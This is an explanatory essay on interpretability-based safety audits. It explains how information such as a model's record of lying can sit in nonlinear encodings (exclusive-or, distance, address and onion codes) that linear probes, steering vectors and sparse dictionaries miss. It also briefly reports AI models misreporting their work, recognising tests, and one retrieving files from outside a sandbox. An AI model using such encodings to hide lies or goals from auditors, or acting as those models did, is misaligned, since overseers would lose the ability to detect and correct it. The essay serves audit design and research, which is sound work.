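# Nonlinear encodings as a gap in interpretability-based safety audits

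## Activations, probes and what it means for information to be stored linearly

A safety audit of an AI model checks whether the model lies, pursues undisclosed goals, or has other properties that would make it dangerous. A black-box audit uses only the model's inputs and outputs. A white-box audit also examines activations, the numbers the network computes between input and output, because they may contain information that the outputs conceal. Most white-box tools rely on the assumption that each concept of interest corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, but networks can store information in other ways. Information has a nonlinear encoding at a layer if no weighted sum of that layer's activations recovers it well. An auditor whose tools look for directions may miss such information and report a clean result, even though the model contains what the auditor was looking for.

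Lie detection will be the running example. Suppose an auditor has a transcript in which a chatbot answers a question, and wants to know whether the answer was a lie. The auditor first needs some way to decide what the chatbot believes. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) credits a model with a belief if the conversation contains clear evidence for it, if the model states it once the pressure to lie is gone, or if the model could not have done well in training without learning it. The paper counts a statement that contradicts such a belief as a lie, whatever the intent behind it.

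### The auditor's instruments

A language model breaks text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The list passes through a stack of layers, each of which adds to the numbers. The activations are the numbers at a given layer and token. To detect a lie, the auditor can append a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?", fill in the answer "Yes." for the model, and record the activations at the end of that answer. Hollinsworth and colleagues do this at six layers, evenly spaced from 30% to 90% of the way through the network. They then repeat it with "No." and take the difference between the two scores, which removes whatever the rest of the conversation contributes to both.

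A feature is a property of the text that the activations might record, such as whether it is a question, whether it mentions dogs, or whether the last answer was a lie. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) defines a feature as any function that assigns a number to each text, so a feature exists whether or not a given model represents it. Not everyone uses the word this way, and *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) considers three definitions without firmly adopting any.

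A linear probe is a classifier that multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. The auditor gets the weights from labelled examples. Logistic regression, the usual method, adjusts the weights until honest and deceptive answers fall on opposite sides of the threshold as often as possible. A simpler method, the mass-mean probe, comes from *The Geometry of Truth* (2023). *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) applies it to deception, using the average activation over deceptive answers minus the average over honest ones as the weights.

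If a model had only two activations, and they averaged (1, 3) for honest answers and (4, 2) for deceptive ones, a linear probe could use the weights (3, −1). The honest average would then score 0 and the deceptive average 10, so a sensible threshold would be 5. A new answer with activations (3, 2) would score 7, and the auditor would flag it. Real probes do the same with thousands of activations. Several of the eight earlier detectors that *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) re-examines are linear probes of this kind, fitted by logistic regression. They read different tokens, such as the last token of a factual statement or the model's reply to the question "Did you lie?". Expressive probes, unlike linear ones, can draw curved boundaries or multiply activations together. The most common kind is a small neural network.

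Researchers usually grade detectors by AUROC, the chance that a random lie scores above a random honest answer. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.0. A detector with a high AUROC can still miss most lies if an auditor can tolerate few false alarms. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports a linear probe for falsification by AI agents with an AUROC of 0.979. When the threshold is set so that 2% of neutral turns raise a false alarm, the probe catches 56.8% of the runs that contain falsification. At a 1% false alarm rate, it catches 18.9%.

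A direction can also be used to change what a model does. A steering direction is a vector added to the activations, or removed from them, for this purpose. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) gave Llama3-8B, an open model from Meta, factual sentences to complete, with false sentences placed before them. Two false sentences cut the probability of the right completion by a factor of about 4.5, compared with true ones in the same place. The researchers then subtracted the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones, and added three times that difference at the eleventh layer. The right completion tended to become more likely again, even with the false sentences still there. A mass-mean probe uses the same kind of difference vector to classify statements as true or false. In a lie-detection audit, the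 auditor would add the vector while the chatbot answers and check whether the answer changes.

Probes and steering directions require an auditor to know in advance which concept to look for, but a sparse dictionary doesn't. A sparse dictionary is a large set of directions, chosen so that each activation can be rebuilt from only a few of them. Researchers usually learn it with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network with two halves. The first half computes a strength for each direction by taking a weighted sum of the activation's entries and setting negative results to zero. The second half scales each direction by its strength and adds the results. Training penalises both the error in the rebuilt activation and the total strength, so nearly all strengths are zero for any given activation.

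In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) built dictionaries of up to 34 million directions for Claude 3 Sonnet, then the mid-sized model of the AI company Anthropic. On average, fewer than 300 directions were active on any token. In one test, they asked the model to forget a word, and it replied that it had, although its architecture makes forgetting the word impossible. They found that one of the directions active just before that answer responds to text about inner conflicts and dilemmas. When they set this direction to twice its normal maximum, the model revealed the word and wrote that it could not forget it.

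### Three claims under one name

The search for directions in activation space rests on the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that networks represent concepts as such directions. The idea goes back to word embeddings, where the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". Elhage and colleagues stated the version that became popular. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counted 2 new papers using the phrase in 2022 and 447 in 2025. It also found that a good part of this literature uses the hypothesis to justify a linear tool without testing it.

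It is not even clear that these papers mean the same thing by it. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) calls it "not one hypothesis but a family". For an auditor, three members of the family matter:

- One dimension: a single number captures how strongly the concept is present.
- Readability: a weighted sum of the activations recovers that number, give or take some noise.
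- Additivity: the activations are a sum of concept directions, each scaled by how strongly its concept is present.

People switch between different senses of "linear" without noticing, and those who popularised the linear representation hypothesis have admitted doing so. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah wrote that the 2022 definition had conflated one-dimensionality with linear behaviour in the mathematical sense. He thinks linear behaviour matters far more. A concept such as the day of the week may need two dimensions, because the days run in a circle, and still add to other concepts and scale with intensity. Most interpretability work would need only small changes to allow for such concepts. If additivity failed, he expects the field would have to start over on many questions. He is unsure whether the definition should include readability as a third criterion.

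Garg and colleagues show that a layer may need more activations for linear probes to read its concepts than it needs to store them recoverably as directions. Suppose that the concepts' contributions to the activations add perfectly, that there are m concepts, and that any one text contains at most k of them. A linear probe for lying takes a weighted sum of the activations, so it also picks up a little of every other concept present whose direction is not at right angles to the probe's weights. With enough concepts present, this interference drowns out the signal. If any decoding method is allowed, on the order of k log(m/k) activations are enough to recover the concepts, but linear decoding needs at least on the order of (k²/log k) log(m/k). Doubling the number of concepts in a text therefore roughly doubles the number of activations required when any method is allowed and nearly quadruples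 it when decoding must be linear. A layer whose size falls between these two bounds can store every concept recoverably as a direction, but a linear probe is not guaranteed to be able to read it.

The inference fails in the other direction too. A model could keep its record of lying along one clean direction and fill the rest of the layer with material that no sum of concepts describes. The lie probe would work beautifully, and its success would say nothing about the rest. This matters when an auditor moves between tools: a linear probe needs only that its own concept is readable, whereas a sparse dictionary uses weighted sums to read its concepts and addition to rebuild the activation, and so leans on readability and additivity for everything it is supposed to cover. Good results from truth probes are weak grounds for trusting a dictionary. (Some writers fold in still more. *Belief Dynamics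 Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) counts the success of steering as a part of linearity.)

The hypothesis that models store concepts linearly doesn't specify how many concepts it covers. If it covers all of them, it already has counterexamples, such as the days of the week, which are stored in a circle. If it covers only some, it can hardly be false, since anyone can reply that a counterexample was not one of those concepts. An auditor can test the kind of claim Lee and colleagues propose instead, which names one model, one place in the network, one feature and one set of data, and states how much error it tolerates.

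### Linear where, and under which labels

Whether a linear probe can detect information can depend on where in the network the activations are taken. Ravfogel and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on sequences containing a subject, its attribute, a second subject and its attribute. In most sequences both attributes were correct, and in the rest both were random. Whether the first pair is true therefore helps predict the second, so training favours a model that encodes it. A linear classifier separated true sequences from false ones using activations from just after the layer's normalisation step, but did no better than chance with those from just before it.

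Normalisation divides each activation vector by its length, which adds no information. In a simplified version of the model that the researchers could analyse on paper, a correct attribute partly cancels against its subject, so true sequences give shorter vectors than false ones. A weighted sum measures length poorly because it gives a vector and its mirror image opposite scores. Dividing by length magnifies what remains in the shorter vectors after the cancellation, and this turns the difference in length into a difference in direction. An auditor who had probed the network just before normalisation would have concluded that it does not track truth.

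In full-sized models the signal is often easier to find. Ravfogel and colleagues separated true from false statements in Llama3-8B with over 95% accuracy at all middle and last layers. But nobody has a good theory of which layers to probe, or an explanation for a mismatch that Lee and colleagues point out: the proofs that training favours linear structure apply only to the last layer, while experiments tend to find the clearest directions in the middle layers.

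Whether a linear probe can read information from a network also depends on the labels the probe is trained to predict. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) describes OthelloGPT, a small transformer that learned to make legal moves in Othello from lists of moves alone. Nonlinear probes could read from its activations whether each square was black, white or empty, but linear probes did badly, which suggested that the network stored the board nonlinearly. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) tested linear probes on the same network with different labels. Linear probes for "black", "white" and "empty" had been 62% to 75% accurate, depending on the layer, compared with about 62% for guessing the most likely state of each square at each point in the game. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty", from the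 point of view of the player about to move, ranged from 91% accuracy at the earliest layer to 99.6% at best.

The players alternate, so "mine" means black on one move and white on the next. To get from "mine" to "black", a probe has to reverse its answer depending on whose turn it is, which a small neural network can do but a weighted sum cannot. The board representation was linear all along under the right labels, which fits a caution from Elhage and colleagues that whether a representation is linear depends on what one takes the features to be.

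This should reassure an auditor less than it does an interpretability researcher, because the auditor chooses labels based on what the audit is meant to detect, such as whether an answer is false. A model might instead track whether an answer fits the role assigned by the prompt. False answers would fit the role of a swindler but not that of an honest expert, so a linear probe for falsehood trained on both roles could perform near chance. The information would be stored linearly under some other set of labels, but the auditor would have to guess them.

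### Why weighted sums became the default

People still use linear probes mostly because they take little compute. The model has already computed the activations, and a linear probe needs only one multiplication for each number in them. The obvious alternative is to have a second language model read the transcript and judge it. According to Hollinsworth and colleagues, such monitors take orders of magnitude more compute than even their most elaborate probes.

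Linear probes also make layers easy to compare. The probe has the same form and number of weights at every layer, so when its accuracy in OthelloGPT rises from 91% to 99.6%, the likely cause is a change in the activations.

One reason to use a linear probe is that it is weak. A powerful classifier with enough labelled examples may learn the task on its own, in which case its accuracy reveals little about the model under study. Lee and colleagues cite Hewitt and Manning's 2019 work on grammar, which restricted the probe to linear maps so that it could not learn to parse sentences itself. Another way to check for this is a control task, which repeats the exercise with arbitrary labels. But a probe too weak to learn the task on its own may also be too weak to find information the network contains, so a linear probe's failure doesn't show whether the information is absent or stored in another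 format.

Elhage and colleagues give a reason not to worry much about nonlinear storage. Each layer of a network begins with weighted sums of the previous layer's output, so the next layer can access a concept stored along a direction in a single step. Nonlinear storage is possible over several layers, but their intuition is that it is generally inefficient. This argument is about what training tends to produce, and an auditor also has to worry about exceptions. A commenter on *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, a LessWrong essay, expects nonlinearity unless someone proves otherwise, and thinks it is wishful to hope that the nonlinear parts are exactly the unimportant ones. Neither view establishes what a tool that looks for directions would miss, or whether that matters for safety.

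## What an audit claims when it finds nothing

How much a missed encoding matters depends on what the auditor goes on to claim. People call an audit clean when it supports any of the following claims, which differ enormously in strength:

- The detector claim: "this detector catches this known behaviour".
- The search claim: "we searched for signs of a hidden objective and found none". A hidden objective is a goal that a model pursues and does not disclose.
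- The inventory claim: "we have listed the model's features and none is dangerous".

An auditor first writes down the claim and its premises to see where the argument assumes that the model stores information linearly.

### Catching a known behaviour

For a lie detector, the detector claim has these premises:

1. The auditor labelled the example answers correctly as lies or honest answers.
2. On examples that the auditor kept out of training, the detector catches most lies at a tolerable false alarm rate.
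3. The answers in the audit resemble those examples in whatever the detector responds to. Linearity enters here, if the detector is a linear probe.

The test measures how well a linear probe can read the model's record of lying in the test examples. If the model stores that record in some other format, the probe does badly and the auditor knows not to make the claim. When the auditor applies the probe to new cases, however, they have to assume that it can still read the record. A model could store the record along one direction when it answers short factual questions and in some other form during a long coding task. The accuracy measured on the factual questions would then not apply to the coding task.

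When the probe flags an answer, it hardly matters whether the model stores information linearly. The auditor can read the transcript, compare the answer with what the model says elsewhere, and decide whether it was a lie. The flag may be a false alarm, but nothing else the model stores, in any format, can make a confirmed lie honest. The same is true of steering. When Templeton and colleagues got Claude 3 Sonnet to admit that it could not forget a word, they needed only one direction to have the expected effect. Their result would hold even if the millions of other directions in their dictionary were meaningless.

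The higher a probe's miss rate, the less reassuring it is when the probe doesn't flag an answer. This is true of any detector, including those that read text. For example, Anthropic runs a classifier over its models' training transcripts to find cases where a model misreports its own work, and designed it to flag only clear-cut ones. For Claude Mythos 5.1, a 2026 model, it flagged 0.18% of episodes in the training environments that earlier models had also gone through. Those episodes probably do contain misreports, but the other 99.82% may contain some too, because the classifier lets doubtful cases pass. A probe on activations can also miss lies because it was designed to flag only clear-cut cases, and it can miss others unintentionally because the model stores information nonlinearly.

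### Searching for a hidden objective

The search claim needs more:

1. If the model had a hidden objective, its activations would contain some sign of it on the inputs that the auditor chose.
2. The auditor's tools can read a sign of that kind. Linearity enters here.
3. The auditor looked at the right layers and tokens, with the right labels, and would have recognised the sign.
4. The auditor found no sign.

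For a linear probe, the premise about tools is that the objective, if present, can be read linearly. A sparse dictionary also requires the objective to be encoded additively. The search cannot test either assumption, because it finds nothing whether the objective is absent or present but unreadable.

To test a probe for lies, the auditor can collect known lies from the audited model and count how many the probe misses. The auditor has no such known examples of a hidden objective, because the model may not have one. The miss rate has to come from other models, usually ones that researchers trained to have a hidden objective. That rate applies only if the audited model would store its objective the way the test models do, so the audit again depends on an assumption about format.

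A discovery is much easier to support than a clean result, because the auditor needs only one readable sign of a hidden objective, confirmed for instance by steering the model and watching its behaviour change. A clean result is a claim about every possible sign, so even one format that the tools cannot read undermines it.

Searches can also miss things that anyone could have read. Anthropic reports that an outside partner was testing Claude Fable 5.1 in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep the model away from other systems. In one of thousands of trials, the model retrieved files from outside the sandbox. The partner then searched further and found that an earlier model, Fable 5, had done the same on the same evaluation. Anthropic rated the incident as low in severity, but it seems nobody noticed the earlier case until they knew from the later one what to look for. An auditor searching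 activations has the same problem, and also doesn't know what format the information is in.

A careful auditor who finds nothing would therefore report which tools they used and how well those tools detected known cases. With invented numbers, the claim might read, "We ran linear probes for deception at six layers on 2,000 transcripts, and they flagged nothing. The same probes caught 80% of lies in models with known hidden objectives." Readers can then see that the auditor tried no nonlinear probes, and can ask whether the test models resemble the audited one.

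### Listing every feature

The inventory claim is an old ambition in interpretability, and people call the strategy behind it enumerative safety. Elhage and colleagues wanted a way to be confident that a model will never do certain things, such as deliberately deceive. They thought that the ability to list all of a model's features would be a promising tool for this. A search covers only the dangers that the auditor thought of, whereas a complete list might also expose the ones that nobody did. Chris Olah, one of the paper's authors, returned to the strategy in a later note, *Interpretability Dreams*. Spelled out, the argument goes like this:

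1. The model's computation breaks down into features.
2. Each feature is a direction, and the activations are sums of these directions. Linearity enters here.
3. The auditor has found all the features. Linearity enters here again, because a method that finds only directions cannot find a feature that isn't one.
4. The auditor understands each feature well enough to tell whether it is dangerous.
5. The list stays complete on inputs unlike those the auditor built it from.
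6. No feature on the list is dangerous.

Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was unclear how anyone might show that a model will never deceive, but they called a complete list of features a significant step towards it. In a footnote, they added that the absence of a "deceptive behaviour" feature isn't quite what they want to establish. A model that understands the world has to represent deception, for example to follow the plot of a novel. They suggested claiming instead that the features for deceptive behaviour take no part in certain circuits, which are groups of connected features that carry out part of the computation. To support this claim, an auditor needs a full account of the connections between features as well as a list of the features. If one feature influences another through a nonlinear encoding, an account in terms of directions may omit that connection.

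They also explain why a complete list is hard to get. Networks seem to store more features at a layer than the layer has activations by using directions that are not quite at right angles to each other, which is called superposition. Removing one feature's direction from the activations therefore also removes part of others, so an auditor can't use the obvious test for a complete list, which is to find and remove features one at a time until nothing is left. Elhage and colleagues thought that researchers could overcome superposition in toy models, but every approach they considered looked very difficult for large ones. They also asked for "mechanistic accounts that hold for the full distribution (and off distribution)", which means that an account must also hold for inputs unlike any the auditor has tried.

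Rare features make this worse. Elhage and colleagues note that language models have information about several of the paper's authors, whose names presumably make up less than one in a million tokens of text. A goal that matters only in one unusual situation could be rarer still, and the ordinary text used to learn a dictionary might never activate its direction. Templeton and colleagues learned a dictionary of 34 million directions and speculated that the model might have orders of magnitude more features.

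Testing the narrow claims recommended in the survey by Lee and colleagues doesn't solve this problem. An auditor could confirm any number of them without learning whether the model has another feature that isn't a direction. All of this also assumes that the dictionary describes its own features faithfully, which must be measured separately.

### The strong feature hypothesis

Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind writing in a personal capacity, argues that enumerative safety depends on what he calls the strong feature hypothesis, which researchers often assume but rarely state. He accepts the weak form of the linear representation hypothesis, that networks represent some things as directions. The strong form is that networks do nothing except operate on such directions. If each direction also has a meaning that people can understand in isolation, a long enough list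 of directions is a complete description of the model. Researchers have found many interpretable directions, but Smith thinks this is good evidence only for the weak form.

Smith doubts that longer lists are more complete. Suppose a model stores coloured shapes by combining one of three colour directions with one of three shape directions. A dictionary with spare capacity could learn nine directions, one for each coloured shape, although the model uses only six. With unlimited capacity, it could learn a direction for every example in its training data. As the list grew, it would describe the model less accurately.

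He also expects some directions to make no sense on their own. A program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, and the counter corresponds to nothing in the program's input or output. If a network has a similar direction, a researcher who looks only at which texts activate it will struggle to work out what it does. The auditor would have the direction on the list but be unable to say whether it was safe.

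The objection that should worry auditors most comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that a system can know something without storing it anywhere as a separate item. AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, may choose one move over another because it searched many moves ahead. In a sense it knows that the move is better, but this knowledge may not be readable anywhere in the network. A model's goal might similarly be a pattern in how it acts over many steps, in which case a complete list of its features could leave the goal out. Expressive probes would not help, since no layer would hold a record of the goal. One commenter on Smith's essay became more inclined to believe that agents' goals work this way.

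The comments were mostly sympathetic. One person reported that steering had worked poorly for many concepts in their experiments, which they took as weak evidence against the strong hypothesis. The most interesting defence of directions was a commenter's loose argument that they would be optimal in layers that both combine concepts and make decisions about them, because combining concepts is easier if each has its own part of the activation space, and a decision draws a boundary with a single direction perpendicular to it. Smith replied that the question is empirical, and that the best reason to believe in linear representations is that researchers keep finding robust examples. If the commenter is right, an auditor can expect a direction for lying at a layer where the network uses whether it is lying to make a decision, but not necessarily at a layer that only passes the information along.

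Another commenter doubted that anyone can currently tell whether the strong hypothesis is false, or true but with many features that mean nothing to humans. Smith thought that evidence could count against it, such as a mechanism with a clear function that is hard to describe in terms of directions, though he admitted that its defenders could always save it by loosening the definition of a feature. An auditor can leave this unresolved because the inventory claim fails either way. The list of features is either incomplete or includes some that nobody can clear.

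Smith later wrote that he should have been more confident and said the hypothesis was wrong. He had come to think it leads to a regress, because if a model understands a concept by activating a feature, something has to explain how the feature understands it. This seems to me a weaker objection to enumerative safety than the one about goals.

An auditor can use a feature that is active whenever the model deceives, even if the feature doesn't explain how the model understands deception. If no feature corresponds to a goal, the auditor has no such signal for it.

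### What a laboratory claims

AI companies publish a system card with a new model, a document that describes the tests they ran on it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low and refers to an earlier document for the argument. That document, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from August, argues that severe and pervasive misalignment which the company doesn't know about is "very unlikely". This is a search claim, and it has four supports:

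- experience with earlier models
- experience with adversarially designed training processes
- the specific training of the models in question
- the alignment assessment, which on its own makes such misalignment "unlikely"

Combining several grounds can justify more confidence than any one of them, but the gain is smaller if they share a blind spot. If the company had cleared its earlier models with the same tools, its experience with those models would add little protection against a format the tools cannot read. The report gives separate headings to limitations such as undetected capabilities, undetected awareness of being tested, and misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, but not to the format in which a model stores information.

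White-box methods are part of the alignment assessment. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, Anthropic says that it "experimented with" three of them as practical tools:

- activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations
- attribution graphs, which trace how features contribute to an output
- features from sparse autoencoders

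By November, white-box methods were used more regularly. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, LessWrong, 2026), the card for Claude Mythos 5.2 describes an investigator with interpretability tools that reviews each transcript from the behavioural tests. A judge then scores each transcript from 1 to 10 on how far the model internally treated the situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or higher on 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5.

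Safety audits seem to rely more on behavioural tests than on interpretability. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) calls the automated behavioural audit "the most comprehensive alignment test we run". In the audit of Mythos 5.1, another model ran about 4,100 sessions with it, based on some 2,100 scenarios, and a judge model scored Mythos 5.1's behaviour on several dozen dimensions. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) lists interpretability as one of four sources that Anthropic draws on, alongside monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts and external testing. External testing doesn't always cover alignment. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, tested Opus 5.5 before its release to see how much it might speed up AI research, but did not try to assess its alignment.

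A white-box miss can still distort the behavioural evidence. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use, so Anthropic needs to know how often this happens. On the judge's scale, a score of 1 means that the awareness is "absent from the readouts", but the model could still have it in a form that the tools did not read. The 43% could therefore be too low, in which case the behavioural results deserve less trust than they would if it were accurate. It could also be too high, if the judge sees connections that aren't there. cheema also objects that the card barely estimates how awareness of being tested changes the model's behaviour, so even with an accurate figure, readers would not know how much to discount those results.

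## How stored information can escape linear probes and steering directions

A linear probe can miss information even when the auditor has perfect labels, unlimited examples and the right layer. For example, suppose a chatbot lies in half of its answers, and one of its activations, x, is equally likely to be −0.2 or 0.2 when it lies and equally likely to be −2 or 2 when it is honest. Squaring x separates lies from honest answers perfectly, because every lie gives 0.04 and every honest answer gives 4.

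Lies and honest answers both average zero, so the weight of a mass-mean probe, which is the difference between the two averages, is also zero. Logistic regression gives a weight of zero too, because the gains from any other weight never outweigh the losses. For example, a small positive weight would improve the prediction for 0.2 and worsen it for −0.2 by about as much, and the same goes for −2 and 2. Least squares also gives zero, because x does not correlate with the label. All three probes therefore give every answer the same score, so each has an AUROC of 0.5.

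Ranking the answers by x itself does no better. Both lie values are between −2 and 2, so a random lie outranks a random honest answer exactly half the time, which gives an AUROC of 0.5. Yet the rule "call it a lie if x is above −1" catches every lie and flags half of the honest answers, for an accuracy of 75% where guessing gets 50%. AUROC doesn't reflect this because it averages over all thresholds, including a threshold of 1, which does worse than guessing because it flags only honest answers. An auditor who looks only at AUROC would conclude that x contains nothing about lying, but a search for the most accurate threshold would show that it contains something.

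The usual steering vector is the same difference between averages, so it is also zero, and adding any multiple of it changes nothing. The averages would not lead an auditor to x, but one who already knew that x mattered could still steer with it. If the model treats values near zero as lies, adding 4 to x would move every answer far from zero and make the model treat it as honest. Subtracting 4 would do the same, whereas opposite pushes along an ordinary concept direction should have opposite effects.

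### What equal averages rule out

*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) proves a general rule that covers this example. If the average activations are the same for lies and honest answers, no activation correlates with the label, and no linear predictor has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess. This holds for every convex loss, meaning one whose graph never bends downwards, such as squared error or logistic loss. If the averages differ, some linear predictor does better than the best constant guess under logistic loss.

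A linear probe's average score over all lies equals its score for the average lie. If the loss is convex, replacing each lie's score with that average does not increase the loss, and the same is true for honest answers. If the average lie and the average honest answer coincide, both classes then get the same score, so some constant does at least as well as the probe. Conversely, suppose a constant is the best that logistic regression can find. The loss must then be flat with respect to every weight, and since its slope is proportional to the difference between the two averages, that difference must be zero.

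The rule applies to expected convex loss, and counting mistakes is not a convex loss, which is why a single cut could reach 75% accuracy. AUROC also falls outside the rule, as He, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*. Suppose that x is always 0 for honest answers, while for lies it is 1 three times out of four and −3 otherwise. Both averages are zero, but x ranks a random lie above a random honest answer 75% of the time, so its AUROC is 0.75. A logistic probe fitted to these answers would still get zero weight and an AUROC of exactly 0.5. A score of 0.5 for a trained probe therefore shows only that this way of choosing the weights found nothing, and another weighted sum may still be useful.

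Two classes with equal averages can still differ in the rest of their distributions. In the four-value example, the variance of x is 0.04 for lies and 4 for honest answers. Two activations could also average zero in both classes but have opposite signs in every lie and matching signs in every honest answer, so the sign of their product would identify the lies. A quadratic probe, which receives squares and products as well as the activations, can detect both kinds of difference. In real data the averages are seldom exactly equal, so an auditor is more likely to see a linear probe score an AUROC of 0.55 than 0.5, and may conclude that the model encodes the concept weakly when it encodes it strongly but mostly nonlinearly.

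Two classes can also have the same average activation over a whole dataset but different averages within parts of it. Belrose et al. used their theorem to build LEACE, a method that makes the class averages equal while changing activations as little as possible. He et al. applied LEACE to image models' activations on chest X-rays, to hide whether a patient had a chest tube. Chest tubes are a treatment for a collapsed lung, so the tube and the diagnosis often occur together. After the erasure, tubes were still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. Similarly, if lies raised an activation in role-play and lowered it in coding tasks, the two effects could cancel out in the overall average. Fitting a separate linear probe for each context would reveal them, but only if the auditor thought to split the data that way.

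### Ways to store a lie out of a linear probe's reach

Suppose one activation is 1 if the chatbot answers "yes" and −1 if it answers "no", and another is 1 if the chatbot believes "yes" is correct and −1 if it doesn't. The answer is a lie when the two differ, so lying is the exclusive-or of answer and belief. Lies have activations (1, −1) or (−1, 1), honest answers have (1, 1) or (−1, −1), and both classes average (0, 0) if all four cases are equally common. A linear probe can recover the answer or the belief from these activations, but it can't separate lies from honest answers. Linear probes for "black" and "white" did badly on OthelloGPT for the same reason.

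*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) tested this case by spreading two such values over 64 activations with a random map. A linear probe for whether they matched scored 0.501, and a quadratic probe scored 1.000. Its tests on two small language models, Pythia-160m and Pythia-410m, show that quadratic probes can miss information too. Linear probes read each separate fact perfectly at every layer tested. Computing from those probes' scores whether exactly one of two facts held took a polynomial of degree 2, but computing whether an odd number of three facts held took degree 3.

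A model that needs to know whether it is lying may compute the exclusive-or of its answer and its belief and store the result along a separate direction, where a linear probe can find it. According to *Compressed Computation* (2025), Marks observed in 2024 that such directions are common in models. He also argued that they create a different problem. If an auditor trains a lie probe only on questions where the model believes the answer is "no", every lie is a "yes", and the probe could learn either concept. The two concepts give opposite results on questions where the right answer is "yes". In the toy network that *Compressed Computation* analyses, reading the exclusive-or takes much larger weights than reading one of its inputs. Since probe training usually penalises large weights, I expect this auditor's probe to learn "yes" rather than "lie".

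A model could also encode a concept as distance from a centre, as the four-value example does with one activation. With many activations, lies might cluster around a point while honest answers surround it on all sides. The two groups would then have the same average but different squared distances from the point. The one-layer transformer that Ravfogel and colleagues trained had something close to this just before normalisation, where the vectors for true and false sequences differed in length. Length may also matter in larger transformers. *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026) proposes, as a working hypothesis for models with standard layer normalisation, that direction mainly governs which tokens the model attends to, while length affects how intensively it processes them and reflects a word's depth in the sentence's grammar. The hypothesis may not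 hold for models that use RMSNorm, a simpler variant.

Two facts can also share one axis at different magnitudes. Let a and b each be 1 or −1, where b records lying and a records something unrelated, and let the activation be a + 0.4b. Lies then give 1.4 or −0.6, and honest answers give 0.6 or −1.4. The averages differ this time, but the AUROC is only 0.75 because a changes the activation more than b does. Reading b requires inferring a from the sign of the activation, subtracting it, and taking the sign of the remainder. A weighted sum cannot do that unless a second activation holds a separately, so whether a code is nonlinear depends on what else the layer contains.

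In an address code, one part of the layer determines where the record of lying is kept. For example, a layer might have 100 slots that each hold 1 or −1. One slot holds the record, the others hold unrelated values, and the record's location changes from text to text. A probe that adds up all the slots has an AUROC of about 0.56. If the location stays the same within one context, a linear probe could read the right slot perfectly there but fail in other contexts.

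Address codes are compact but fragile. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (Vompa, 2026) compares them to computer memory, where a small error in an address returns something entirely different. A small error along a direction does proportionally small damage. Training adjusts a network in small steps and needs small changes to have small effects, so Vompa considers address codes "intractable (but not impossible)" to learn. This is a reason to expect few strict address codes from ordinary training, though testers can still plant one in a model. The argument is weaker for the other codes discussed here, which either don't have such abrupt changes or can work without them.

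### The onion code

Ordinary training has produced a code that linear tools miss. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained gated recurrent units (GRUs) to read up to nine random tokens from a set of 30 and then repeat them. A GRU reads one token at a time and stores all its information about earlier tokens in a single list of numbers, called the state. Learned gates control how much of each new token enters the state. Networks with states of 48 to 1,024 numbers all learned the task, the smallest with 95% accuracy.

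The researchers expected each position in the sequence to have its own directions in the network's state. To test this, they ran a network on two sequences, copied the values along the supposed directions for some positions from one state into the other, and checked whether the network then repeated the sequence with those tokens swapped. This worked in the largest networks, while in medium-sized ones the directions stood for pairs of neighbouring tokens. Neither version worked in networks whose state held 48 or 64 numbers, so the researchers examined the gates. In a network with 1,024 numbers, different gates closed sharply at different times, which reserved part of the state for each position. In one with 64, all the gates closed gradually and together, which suggested that the network might be marking a token's position by the scale at which it stored the token.

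Several tokens can also share one axis if each is stored at a different scale. For example, three tokens that are each 1 or −1 can be stored at scales 1, 0.4 and 0.16, so the sequence (1, −1, 1) becomes 1 − 0.4 + 0.16 = 0.76. The result is positive, so the first token is 1. Subtracting 1 leaves −0.24, so the second is −1. Adding back 0.4 leaves 0.16, so the third is 1. The GRU can do the same with vectors, because it receives each token it outputs as its next input and can remove that token from the state before producing the next. The researchers call this an onion representation.

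To confirm it, they edited the state. They learned one vector for each token and a scale for each position, and replaced a token by adding the difference between the new and old vectors at the scale for its position. At size 64, the network then produced the edited sequence 87% of the time. When they fixed two of the parameters that determine the scale instead of learning them, this fell to 21%. They also trained probes to recover the sequence from the state:

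| Accuracy by size of state (%) | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit: separate directions for each position | 0 | 0 | 1 | 18 | 91 | 100 |
| Edit: directions for pairs of tokens | 1 | 1 | 54 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| Edit: onion | 83 | 87 | 89 | 91 | 95 | 94 |
| Linear probe | 1 | 1 | 31 | 89 | 97 | 99 |
| Small neural network as probe | 2 | 4 | 55 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
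| Onion probe | 92 | 97 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

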